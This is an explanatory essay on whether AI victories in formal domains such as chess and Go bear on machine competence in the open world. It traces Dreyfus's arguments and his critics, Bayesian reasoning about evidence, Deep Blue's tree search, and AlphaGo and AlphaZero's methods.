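# How well the argument that formal domains are special has held up in AI

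## The argument that formal domains are special

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have built machines that do things people once thought needed a mind, from playing checkers to proving theorems. Critics have often replied that these tasks have fixed rules and clear goals, which ordinary life lacks, so success at them is no reason to expect machines that can cope with ordinary life. They made this argument about chess, then Go, then protein structures and mathematics.

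A *formal domain* is a task in which explicit rules fix every possible state, every allowed move and the condition for success. Chess is the standard example. A position consists of the locations of the pieces on 64 squares and a few other facts, such as whose turn it is and whether a king may still castle. The rules determine which moves are legal and define checkmate as a win, and nothing outside the game affects either.

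The *open world* covers situations in which nobody can give a fixed list of relevant facts, moves or goals in advance. Running a household is one example. Someone cooking dinner may need to know that the oven runs hot, that a guest does not eat pork, or that the child upstairs has gone quiet. The available moves include phoning a neighbour or ordering pizza instead, and nobody has specified what counts as success.

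A domain can be formal and still be hard for a computer. The rules of chess fit on a couple of pages, yet no computer could play through all the games they allow. This gap between what the rules allow and what a machine can work through in practice is important in the best-known version of the argument.

### Dreyfus's table

That version comes from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, recounts that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited Dreyfus to evaluate its AI work and released his report over the objections of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, AI pioneers whose programs he had attacked. The report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), described the same sequence in game playing, problem solving and translation: quick success on simple tasks, then bold predictions,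 then a stall. Pattern recognition, the fourth field Dreyfus surveyed, had no easy early successes, and in his view work on it began late and soon stalled.

Dreyfus's explanation was that people rely on three abilities that digital computers lack. The first is "fringe consciousness", a vague awareness of many cues at once, as when someone notices a clock only because it has stopped ticking. The second is the ability to tell what is essential to a problem from what is accidental. The third is tolerance of ambiguity. People understand "Stand near me" without defining it exactly, even though it means something different to a child in a crowd than to a fellow scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four kinds by how much they draw on these abilities.

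| Kind of activity | What marks it | Examples | Verdict for digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context play no part; people learn it by repetition | Memorising nonsense syllables, trial and error in a maze, word-by-word translation from a dictionary | Suitable |
| Non-formal | Everything depends on meaning and context, which nobody has spelled out; people learn it from examples | Riddles, translating a natural language, recognising varied or distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" |
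| Simple formal | Meanings are explicit and independent of context; people learn it by rule | Nim, tic-tac-toe, checkers, proofs in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Suitable |
| Complex formal | Like simple formal in principle, but too large to work through in practice | Chess, Go, proofs in undecidable mathematics, finding complex patterns in noise | Amenable "to only a small extent" |

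(Mathematics is decidable where some mechanical procedure can settle every statement, and undecidable where no such procedure exists.)

Complex formal tasks get a low mark even though chess has rules as exact as those of tic-tac-toe. Dreyfus argued that the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves considered, so a program cannot check them all and needs rules of thumb for what to ignore. Programmers take these rules from human players, who talk of a piece being "in danger" or a position looking weak. But what counts as danger depends on the rest of the board, and a human player makes the notion only as precise as the situation requires. On this view, playing chess calls for the same abilities as solving a riddle or translating a text.

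This argument depends heavily on the distinction between simple and complex formal tasks, which soon looked doubtful. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in The New York Review of Books in 1973 that, with an average of five available moves, the possibilities twenty moves ahead outnumber the microseconds in a year. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had already attacked the same point in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), which took 7 legal moves per position as a plausible average for checkers and 30 for chess. Looking six moves ahead then means about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. The difference is large, but it is one of quantity, and faster machines reduce its practical importance.

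Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) reprints the table but removes checkers from the simple formal examples, and treats the best checkers program as a partial success on a complex formal task. Dreyfus now describes complex formal behaviour as "in principle reproducible but in fact intractable". He is firmer about non-formal behaviour than he was in the report, calling it "impossible in principle" to reproduce adult behaviour of this kind directly by discrete techniques.

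### Facts that nobody can list

The verdict on non-formal activity rests on an argument about relevance. Dreyfus reasoned that a digital computer can use a fact only if someone has given it that fact as an explicit, separate item. But in everyday life, almost any fact may matter on some occasion, as in his example of betting on horses. A machine would never finish examining every possibly relevant fact before acting, and if it left some out to save time, it would sometimes omit the decisive one.

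Dreyfus thought that checking neglected facts at random would not keep a machine from excluding some of them for good, because a random draw needs a list of the facts, or at least of the kinds of fact there are. Such a list exists for chess, where a finite stock of concepts determines every position that can arise, but not for the real world. In his account, people manage because the facts they are not attending to stay on the fringe of consciousness and come to their notice when needed.

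*What Computers Can't Do* argues that giving a machine the facts that usually matter in each kind of situation isn't enough, because the machine must first identify which situation it is in. A knife normally means a meal in a home, but something else in a hospital or a fight. The machine can identify the setting only from features of the scene, and which features matter depends on a wider context that it must also identify. The rules for choosing a context therefore need further rules, with no natural stopping point.

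This argument is serious when applied to machines whose programmers write down facts and rules for using them, but weaker when applied to machines in general. Papert pointed out that a person deciding under time pressure also overlooks facts, and that someone else would sometimes have done better, so a machine that does this shares a human failing. He thought Dreyfus kept switching between two standards, proving that machines could not have infallible intelligence and then writing as though he had ruled out ordinary intelligence. Williams made much the same complaint in The New York Review of Books, and added that telling the essential from the inessential is most of what solving a problem consists of, rather than a special human method for doing it. Saying that machines lack this ability therefore repeats that they cannot solve the problem and gives no reason why.

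Even if nobody can list what is relevant, a program might learn a sense of relevance from examples, as children seem to. In 1965 Dreyfus dismissed this possibility for language, arguing that learning a language already requires the human abilities in question. His 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* was more careful, describing its target as the attempt to program a fully formed adult intelligence. It said that the prospects of a "child computer" depended on facts about learning that psychologists did not yet have.

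### Three claims in one argument

Papert complained that Dreyfus conflated three separate claims: that a limit exists, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit was close. A different division is more useful for judging sixty years of machine successes, because the reply "but that was a formal task" can mean at least three things.

One version of the argument, the *evidence claim*, is that success in a formal domain should not change anyone's estimate of AI's future competence in the open world. Dreyfus made this claim with a comparison that is now better remembered than the rest of his report. Two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. He was still making the argument nearly half a century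 later, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012).

The argument can also mean that the particular system or method that won in the formal domain will not carry over to open-world tasks. This *transfer claim* appears in the 1965 report as a warning that rules of thumb that work for proving theorems need not reveal anything about how to understand a sentence.

It can also mean that a particular kind of machine cannot become competent in the open world at all, which is the *ceiling claim*. Dreyfus made this claim about digital computers. He allowed that some other device might one day do what brains do, and even that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations that govern it. He set that possibility aside because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. Williams thought Dreyfus had conceded more than he noticed. If people understand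 a physical system well enough to build one that behaves intelligently, it is hard to see why they could not also model it on a digital computer.

Dreyfus held all three claims, but one could be true without the others. Suppose a machine has just won at chess, and we don't yet know whether a machine can do housework.

The evidence claim could be true even if methods transfer from formal domains to other domains and no ceiling exists. Suppose the method behind a chess machine also works in kitchens, and machines eventually run households. If the machine was going to win at chess however housework turned out, its victory is not evidence about housework.

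Even if the only true claim is that skill in formal domains doesn't transfer, so that a chess program never learns to fold a shirt, the program's victory still shows that computing has become cheap and that research teams have become good at using it. Both help a different program that does learn to fold shirts, so anyone who raised their estimate of AI's prospects outside formal domains on the day of the chess match was right to do so.

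The ceiling claim could also be true on its own, though this would be a stranger case. The chess method would carry over to planning the week's shopping, and sensible observers would raise their estimates for the rest of the housework. Then a barrier nobody had found would stop every machine short of running a home. The observers would have reasoned well from evidence that happened to be misleading.

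Showing that a chess program cannot fold shirts supports the transfer claim but does not affect the ceiling claim. When a later machine does fold shirts, it refutes the ceiling claim for that task, but it does not show that the chess match was good evidence that a machine could do it.

### When a success is evidence

The evidence claim has an exact form in probability theory. Let H be the hypothesis that machines will become competent in the open world by some date, and S a success in a formal domain. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a reasonable person should assign to H after seeing S:

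$$P(H \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(S \mid H)\,P(H) + P(S \mid \text{not-}H)\,P(\text{not-}H)}$$

How strongly the success S supports H depends on how likely S was if H is true, compared with how likely it was if H is false. If S was equally likely either way, it is no evidence for H, however impressive it is.

Suppose an observer starts by giving H a probability of 0.2. If a chess victory was 90% likely whether or not household machines are on the way, the formula gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72), which is still 0.2. If the victory was 90% likely with household machines on the way but only 45% likely otherwise, the formula gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.36), or one third. The observer should still bet against household machines, but at odds of 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

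The disagreement is therefore over the second likelihood. A sceptic has to argue that both likelihoods are 0.9, by showing that the success depended on things the open world lacks, such as a complete set of rules to search through. An enthusiast has to find some cause that the chess victory shares with future household machines, such as faster hardware or better learning methods. Enthusiasts often rely, without saying so, on an assumption that Williams identified in his review in The New York Review of Books, that going from simple to complex is just going from less to more. Dreyfus rejected it. Neither the assumption nor its denial is obvious, and people choose the numbers for the formula mostly according to which one they believe.

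Repeated successes strengthen the case for H only if they are reasonably independent. Three independent successes, each twice as likely if H is true as if it is false, would raise the observer's probability for H from 0.2 to about 0.67. If cheaper chips explain all three, the second and third add little evidence to the first.

If success is equally likely with or without H, then so is failure, so failures in formal domains are also no evidence about H. Under the 0.9 and 0.45 figures, a failure would lower the observer's probability for H from 0.2 to about 0.04; under 0.9 and 0.9, it would change nothing. Yet Dreyfus counted stalled programs for chess and theorem proving among his signs that the boundary was near. His theory gives him a reason to, since it holds that chess draws on the same human abilities as everyday life. But by that reasoning, a machine that plays superb chess should surprise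 him and shift his view. The claim that formal successes are no evidence fits his table for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, Go and hard mathematics, unless one decides afterwards that these tasks never needed the human abilities, which is a different theory from the one he published.

### How to score the predictions

Scoring the forecasts in this dispute starts from their original wording, because the dispute is old enough for people to misremember having been right. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend this as a guard against hindsight. They apply it to Dreyfus, judging him by his 1965 text even though he later said that he had never claimed AI's achievements were impossible. They call him remarkably prescient about the fading of early optimism and the trouble computers would have with ambiguity, but mark him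 down for suggesting that computers were near the limit of what they could do.

Exact wording can also help a sceptic. When a program that learns from examples succeeds at a non-formal task, it is evidence against the 1965 report, which ruled out significant progress on such tasks for all digital computers. It is much weaker evidence against the 1972 book, which left open the possibility of progress through learning. Some wording is too vague to apply this exactly. Papert, for example, could find no criterion for "significant developments". In such cases, Armstrong and colleagues advise using the most reasonable version of the claim that can be tested, without exaggerating or weakening it to suit one's own view.

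A prediction's date is judged separately from the event it predicts. In 1957, Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Computers eventually beat every human player, but not by 1967, so he was right about the event and wrong about the date. A claim that machines can never do something has no date, and it is proved wrong whenever a machine does it. A claim that the boundary is near implies a short deadline, even if its author names no year.

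The same standard applies to enthusiasts. Brey records two failed predictions: Simon's in 1965 that computers would be able to do any task a human could by 1985, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's in 1967 that the field would reach all its important goals within a generation. Forecasts from either camp also need to be assessed by someone other than the forecaster. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999, broken into 172 statements. Allowing two years' grace, 42% of the volunteers' assessments were "true" or "weakly true", which the researchers thought impressive for such specific predictions. A review that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108.

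## Chess

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon predicted at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that, within the same period, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about what such programs are like. Simon had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

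By November 1967 the chess prediction had failed. Mac Hack, the strongest program to have played people in tournaments, had played in four that year, winning three games, drawing three and losing twelve. No computer had produced the important theorem Simon predicted either. His other two predictions are harder to assess, because he had not said which critics would judge the music or how to count theories in psychology. Some psychologists were writing their theories as programs by then, but most were not.

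### What Dreyfus wrote about chess

In his 1965 report, Dreyfus followed the chess prediction with some glee. A program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player in 1956 on a six-by-six board. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw then wrote a program for the full board, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote, two years before the prediction's deadline.

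Dreyfus argued that a chess player does two different things, which he called zeroing in and counting out. In a transcript Simon published, a player notices that an enemy rook is undefended (zeroing in) and only then works through a line of play in which a pawn advances, the bishop retreats, and the queen gives check and takes the rook (counting out). Computers can count out, but Dreyfus saw no sign that the player had found the rook by checking the pieces one after another. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers well under a hundred positions before moving.

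Dreyfus gave different answers about what limit this placed on machines. Programs of the time used heuristics (rules of thumb) to decide which moves to ignore, and since these sometimes discard the winning move, he concluded that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". On the next page he called this only a practical objection for a finite game like chess, because "in principle" a machine could calculate all the possibilities. A few pages later, he argued that the definition of danger depends partly on forced mates, whose definition depends in turn on which pieces are in danger. A program that kept refining its definitions would end in a loop, and at that point, he wrote, the limits of a heuristic program would be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

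These statements are consistent, but only because the concession about calculating everything has so little practical effect. One estimate current in the 1960s was that there are about 10^120 paths through a game of chess. A machine that checked 200 million of them every second would need more than 10^111 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The practical alternative was to consider nearly every move to a limited depth and then estimate roughly who stood better. Dreyfus rejected this too. He wrote that nobody could follow the branches "even far enough" to judge reliably whether one deserved more attention. That was a guess about quantities, though he gave no numbers for chess.

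### Mac Hack and Papert's reply

Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and a good chess player, had meanwhile written Mac Hack, which used about fifty heuristics drawn from his own knowledge of the game. In February 1967 it received a rating of 1239, roughly that of a weak club player, and it later beat a man rated 1510 in a tournament. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost badly. A computing newsletter reprinted the game, adding only Dreyfus's own line about amateur chess. He protested that the line was a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction.

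Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have made the statement had he known that a strong program was about to appear. Dreyfus had written that "significant developments" in this kind of task must await an entirely different sort of computer. Papert argued that if Mac Hack was not significant, because it fell short of the world championship, then Dreyfus had ruled out only superhuman play, and AI researchers were not deluded in hoping for ordinary competence. If Mac Hack was significant, he argued, then Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed within two years, and nobody had reason to trust it for translation or vision.

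The dilemma works well against Dreyfus's suggestion that the boundary was near, but less well against the idea that a boundary exists somewhere. Papert's more lasting criticism was that Dreyfus never asked how large or fast a computer was. Dreyfus's theory of computation, Papert wrote, "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Even if the failures of the early programs showed that their tasks were too much for the machines they ran on, they would not show what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do.

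Papert also defended Simon against the charge of hiding his difficulties. Dreyfus had read a 1962 article as hinting that the championship was close. According to Papert, the article described rules human subjects followed to find checkmating combinations, and four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon openly called the existing chess programs mediocre. That clears Simon of deception, although his forecast was off by thirty years.

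### Hofstadter's speculation

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person. If invited to play, it might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

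Dreyfus, writing in 1965, and Hofstadter both assumed that the best human chess draws on abilities people use everywhere else. Dreyfus concluded that chess programs would stall, while Hofstadter concluded that a program that didn't stall would have those abilities. Deep Blue won by searching huge numbers of positions, which counted against their shared assumption.

### How Deep Blue worked

IBM's Deep Blue chose its moves by *tree search*. A program using this method lists every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each, and continues to a chosen depth, since it can almost never reach the end of the game. It then scores the positions it has reached. Programmers measure depth in half-moves, each of which is one turn by one player.

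At the end of each line, an *evaluation function* gives the position a number, with higher numbers better for White. Losing White's queen lowers the number a lot, and having White's bishops stuck behind their own pawns lowers it a little. The program then works backwards up the tree, assuming that White will always choose the move leading to the highest number and Black the one leading to the lowest. When it reaches the current position, it plays the move with the best number for its side.

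The trouble is the size of the tree. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking six half-moves ahead produces

$$35^6 = 1{,}838{,}265{,}625$$

end positions, or about 1.84 billion.

*Alpha-beta pruning* removes most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program is playing White and has found that a knight move keeps the game level. It then considers a bishop move, and the first reply it examines wins White's queen for nothing. The program can reject the bishop move without examining Black's other 34 replies, because the move is already worse than the knight move and a better reply for Black would only make it worse still. Alpha and beta are the best results that each side is sure of getting so far.

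The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves, and it is greatest when the best move always comes first. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, the program then needs only one move at each of White's turns, but every reply by Black. Over six half-moves that makes 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 end positions, or 35³. To prove that White can get no more than this score, it needs every move by White and one good reply to each, which is 35³ again. One line of play belongs to both proofs, so the total is

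$$35^3 + 35^3 - 1 = 85{,}749.$$

If a program always tried the best move first, it would search about 86,000 positions instead of 1.84 billion. A program can't identify the best move before searching, but it can approximate this ordering well, for instance by trying captures first. Good programs of the period searched trees within about 50% of the ideal size.

The rest was speed. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the 480 custom chess chips that supplied most of the machine's computing power. One of Hsu's original aims in building Deep Thought, a predecessor, was to see what would happen if someone made a leading chess machine about a thousand times faster. This was nearly the same experiment that Papert had accused Dreyfus of never imagining.

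Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, which a columnist in the Washington Examiner calculated as 36 billion in the three minutes available for an average move. Counting only end positions, that is enough for a full search of six half-moves but not seven, which would need 64 billion. With ideal pruning, it is enough for twelve. Deep Blue searched less evenly, following some forcing lines much further than others, but the calculation shows why pruning and hardware mattered together. Pruning roughly doubles the depth a machine can reach at a given speed.

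Dreyfus objected that every known heuristic either threw out good moves or left the tree growing exponentially. Alpha-beta pruning discards only moves that cannot change the result, and researchers had known since 1958 that such pruning was possible. The tree still grows exponentially, as Dreyfus said, but programs could search deeply enough to beat a world champion anyway. Programmers also didn't need a perfect definition of when a piece is in danger, because a program with a crude one can play out the captures and check whether the piece survives.

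The IEEE Computer Society's online biography *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts Simon's two chess programs, which imitated the selective search of human players, with stronger programs that relied on massive computing power. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that wherever anyone had compared the two approaches, programs without human-style heuristics did as well or better. Simon was right that a computer would win, and Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's method, but neither expected brute-force search to beat the champion.

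### The match and the television debate

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in Philadelphia in 1996. The rematch in New York was level after five games, and Deep Blue won it by taking the sixth on 11 May 1997. Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's technical adviser, blamed the loss on pressure and above all on the second game, in which Kasparov resigned a position he could have drawn because he assumed that a computer playing so well had calculated everything. Matches between leading players and other programs in 2002 and 2003 ended in draws. These results suggest that machines were only level with the best players for a few years, though they pulled away after that.

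The day after the match, the American television programme The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer hosted a discussion between Friedel, Dreyfus and the philosopher Daniel Dennett of Tufts University. Dreyfus called the win a real achievement in rapid calculation, but said it had "no significance at all" for whether computers would become intelligent in the world people live in. He argued that chess is cut off from the rest of human life, so a fast enough machine can search enough possibilities to find a winning line. Everyday life, he said, has no such set of possibilities to search, and people get through it using their bodies, their emotions and an implicit grasp of things such as obstacles and insults that they could never fully state as facts.

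Dennett replied that the sceptics were moving the goalposts. He said that thirty years earlier Dreyfus had been sure no machine could ever play chess, and had said so in an early edition of his book. Dennett thought that talk of human intuition mostly reflects ignorance of how people do things. If nobody had known how Deep Blue worked, he argued, its intuition would have impressed everyone.

Dreyfus said he had put up for 35 years with the story that he had claimed computers couldn't play chess. He denied ever claiming this, and explained that his sentence about amateur chess described the programs of 1965. He said he had held from the beginning that chess was a formal game at which computers could in principle reach world champion level.

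The 1965 text supports Dreyfus on the wording. It doesn't contain a statement that a computer could never play chess, its line about amateur chess describes existing programs, and it includes the words "in principle". Dreyfus had also suggested that a person who zeroed in and left the counting out to a machine would be "a formidable opponent". His 1972 book also called complex formal tasks reproducible in principle, so it gives Dennett no better support for the word "ever".

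Dennett was closer on the substance. Dreyfus had granted that a computer could in principle calculate the entire game, but Deep Blue came nowhere near doing that. It searched far enough to judge well, which Dreyfus had said nobody could do. In 1997 Dreyfus presented such search as the obvious reason computers win, and said everybody had known they eventually would. Dennett agreed that people in computing had known for a couple of decades, but that goes back only to the late 1970s. A reader of the 1965 report, which classed chess with the tasks computers could manage "to only a small extent", would not have expected a machine champion.

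Dennett, who was working with the roboticist Rodney Brooks at MIT on a humanoid robot called Cog, then asked Dreyfus to name a few tasks that Cog would never be able to do, and to promise not to object later that it had done them in the wrong style. Dreyfus named one, understanding natural language, but said his prediction applied only if Cog's makers programmed it as a "symbolic rule-using robot". He saw no reason why a computer that simulated the way neurons work should not be intelligent.

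This prediction was better than most in the dispute because it named both a task and a kind of machine. It also made the style of the machine part of the test, which Dennett had asked Dreyfus not to do. It was narrower than Dreyfus's 1965 claim that simulating the brain on a digital computer was impossible in practice.

### Between the two camps

After the 1996 match, the AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admitted the mistake and looked for a position between those who celebrated Deep Blue and those who dismissed it. He agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could not recognise or pick up a chess piece, or talk about the game it had just won.

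McDermott rejected the more popular reason for denying that Deep Blue was intelligent, which was that it only searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as no single neuron understands chess. If grandmasters owed their skill to comparing the board with 10,000 positions they had studied, the right one would just occur to them, and observers would call it insight. If a computer did the same thing, anyone could watch it check all 10,000. McDermott called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, and compared denying that it thinks about chess to denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

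This is a good answer to the complaint about blindness. Dennett took the idea further ten years later in MIT Technology Review (2007). He described Kasparov's brain as, so far as anyone knows, a massively parallel search engine with excellent pruning, and wrote that there was no evidence yet that its methods were all that different from Deep Blue's. But he also granted that Kasparov could recognise and skip huge regions of the tree that the machine had to search, and that their search trees must have had very different shapes. A player who needs to examine a hundred positions where a machine needs billions has an ability the machine lacks, even if that ability is also computation. It might well be the part of chess skill that is useful outside chess.

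Between the two matches, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's speculation, since a program built "on the narrowest possible principles" could already beat almost anyone. Deep Blue could not define checkmate or determine whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Yet Davis thought Hofstadter was profoundly right in another sense, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping outside the game to work out the machine's weaknesses and then exploiting them.

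Kasparov lost the rematch a year later. Davis had allowed that a future program might win, but said that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more adaptable. That is plausible, but it means the 1996 result was a weak test of the value of abstraction. If Kasparov's win supported that value, his defeat should have counted a little against it, at least within chess.

### The AI effect

Dennett was complaining about what people in the field call the *AI effect*: once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. Papert had described the habit in 1968, observing that however well a machine plays, a critic can say that it didn't learn the game, or, if it did, that it learned under special formal conditions, and so on, always demanding more proof. In 1997 even IBM, whose machine had won, gave the short answer "no" when asked whether Deep Blue used artificial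 intelligence. *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (Taylor and Bringsjord, 1997), a pair of contributions to an academic mailing list, quotes this from IBM's answers to common questions about the machine. Larry Taylor's response was "Ridiculous." A post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007), noted that people had begun to say of poker what they used to say of chess.

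Some of this revision is just moving the goalposts, but some of it is learning. Anyone who believed in 1979 that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess had learned by 1997 that this was false, and it would have made no sense to keep using chess as the test. But a person who was wrong about chess should also be less sure that the next task requires general intelligence, because that belief rests on the same kind of judgement.

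The opposite mistake is to read too much into a machine's performance. Friedel reported that Kasparov felt the machine was forming plans and trying to trick him, and Dennett thought it entirely appropriate to treat the machine that way. One sacrifice had struck Kasparov as a spark of human intelligence. According to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, later revealed that the move was a glitch. The program had failed to select a best move, and a safeguard made it play one at random.

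### The three claims after Deep Blue

The claim that the winning system or method would not carry over to the open world held up very well. Deep Blue's chips could only play chess. Its search needed a complete list of legal moves, the exact result of each, and a usable score for the position at the end of each line it searched. Someone cooking dinner for guests has none of these. Dennett did not dispute the claim on television. He called chess programming an offshoot from the most interesting work in AI, largely for the reasons Dreyfus gave.

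The evidence claim, which Dreyfus expressed on television as "no significance at all", was nearly right about Deep Blue, but for a reason missing from his 1965 theory. The win depended on features of chess that everyday life lacks, so it was likely whether or not machines would ever handle everyday life. The observer from the earlier example gives competence in the open world a probability of 0.2. If the win was 90% likely if such competence was coming and 80% likely otherwise, the observer should raise that probability to about 0.22.

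Deep Blue's win had some significance beyond chess, though not much, and even people who doubted that machines would ever think recognized it. In *How Hard Is Chess*, published in Time during the match, the computer scientist David Gelernter doubted that anyone would build a machine with a mind, but he thought the result taught people something about computer science, a field he called "plodding but not easily discouraged". Chess had proved far harder than the optimists of the 1950s imagined, and outsiders had tended to dismiss the effort. McDermott saw a more direct link, because he expected the kind of computing power behind Deep Blue to drive sensors, wheels and grippers too. Deep Blue's custom chips weaken his case somewhat, since much of its speed was of no use for anything but chess.

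Deep Blue's win removed one piece of evidence for the ceiling claim without refuting it. Dreyfus could no longer cite stalled chess programs as a sign of where the ceiling was, because a digital computer had beaten the world champion without the human abilities he thought chess required. His argument now depended on the open world, where he had accepted language as the test.

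## Go and later games

After Deep Blue's win, Go was the classic board game that computers still played badly. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Dreyfus's 1965 table had put Go in the same row as chess, but programmers found Go much harder than chess.

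Eleven weeks after Kasparov's defeat, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs: "Brute-force searching is completely and utterly worthless for Go." Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, thought it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at the game. He said a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of learning. The reporter wrote that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence.

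There were two good reasons for pessimism about computer Go. First, a Go player chooses among about 200 moves on average, compared with 35 in chess. Even with pruning, a search of 14 half-moves would cover about ten thousand trillion positions, and a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose one move. Second, the positions at the end of the search were hard to score, because Go stones, unlike chess pieces, are all alike, and a single stone can decide whether a large group survives. Fotland had given his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas so that it could ignore all but five or ten moves per turn, but it was still weak.

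In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. According to Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo*, AI experts had thought even 2030 was optimistic for such a win. Hut had predicted a hundred years, and it took less than nineteen. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," he told the same reporter for The New York Times' *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army* (2016). The reporter also withdrew the statement about what such a victory would mean, writing that it "doesn't seem so true anymore".

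Fotland's view has held up better than Hut's. Fotland had said that a program would have to "play smart like a person", and AlphaGo did focus its search on a few plausible moves, much as people do, although nobody had to work out how people do it first.

### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

AlphaGo combined tree search with two neural networks. A neural network is a program that uses many adjustable values, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training gradually adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones.

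The *policy network* gives each legal move in a position a probability, so the program doesn't have to consider all 200 moves. According to PBS, DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves by human experts until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, when the previous record was 44%. AlphaGo then improved on this by playing against itself. The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to follow each line to the end of the game.

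The search builds its tree one position at a time. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly picks a move until it arrives at a position it has not examined. In each position *s* along the way, it picks the move *a* for which this sum is highest:

$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average value of the positions the program has found so far by playing that move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P* is the policy network's probability for the move. *N(s)* is the number of times the program has already chosen a move in this position, *N(s,a)* is the number of times it chose this move, and *k* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the program has seldom tried.

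Suppose the program has made 100 choices among three moves, and *k* is 1.

| Move | Average value | Network's probability | Times tried | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The program tries C next, although A looks much better, because one trial is not enough to rule C out. If the second trial goes no better, C's sum drops to about 0.44 and the program returns to A. If C turns out to be strong, its average rises and the program keeps exploring it.

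When the program reaches a new position, it estimates the position's value and includes that estimate in the average for every move that led there. (The 2016 version also played the game out quickly to the end and combined the result with the estimate.) After repeating this thousands of times, it plays the move it has tried most often.

In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. It started with the rules and random play, and used one network in place of the previous two. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) reports that it trained by playing five million games against itself in three days. AlphaGo Zero then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

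AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced, extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its network produces move probabilities **p** and a value *v* for each position. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the following quantity small:

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

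Here *z* is the final result of the game, so the first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. In the second term, **π** is the share of the search that went to each move. If the network gave a move a probability of 0.1 and 40% of the search then went to that move, training pushes the 0.1 up towards 0.4. The last term keeps the weights from growing too large.

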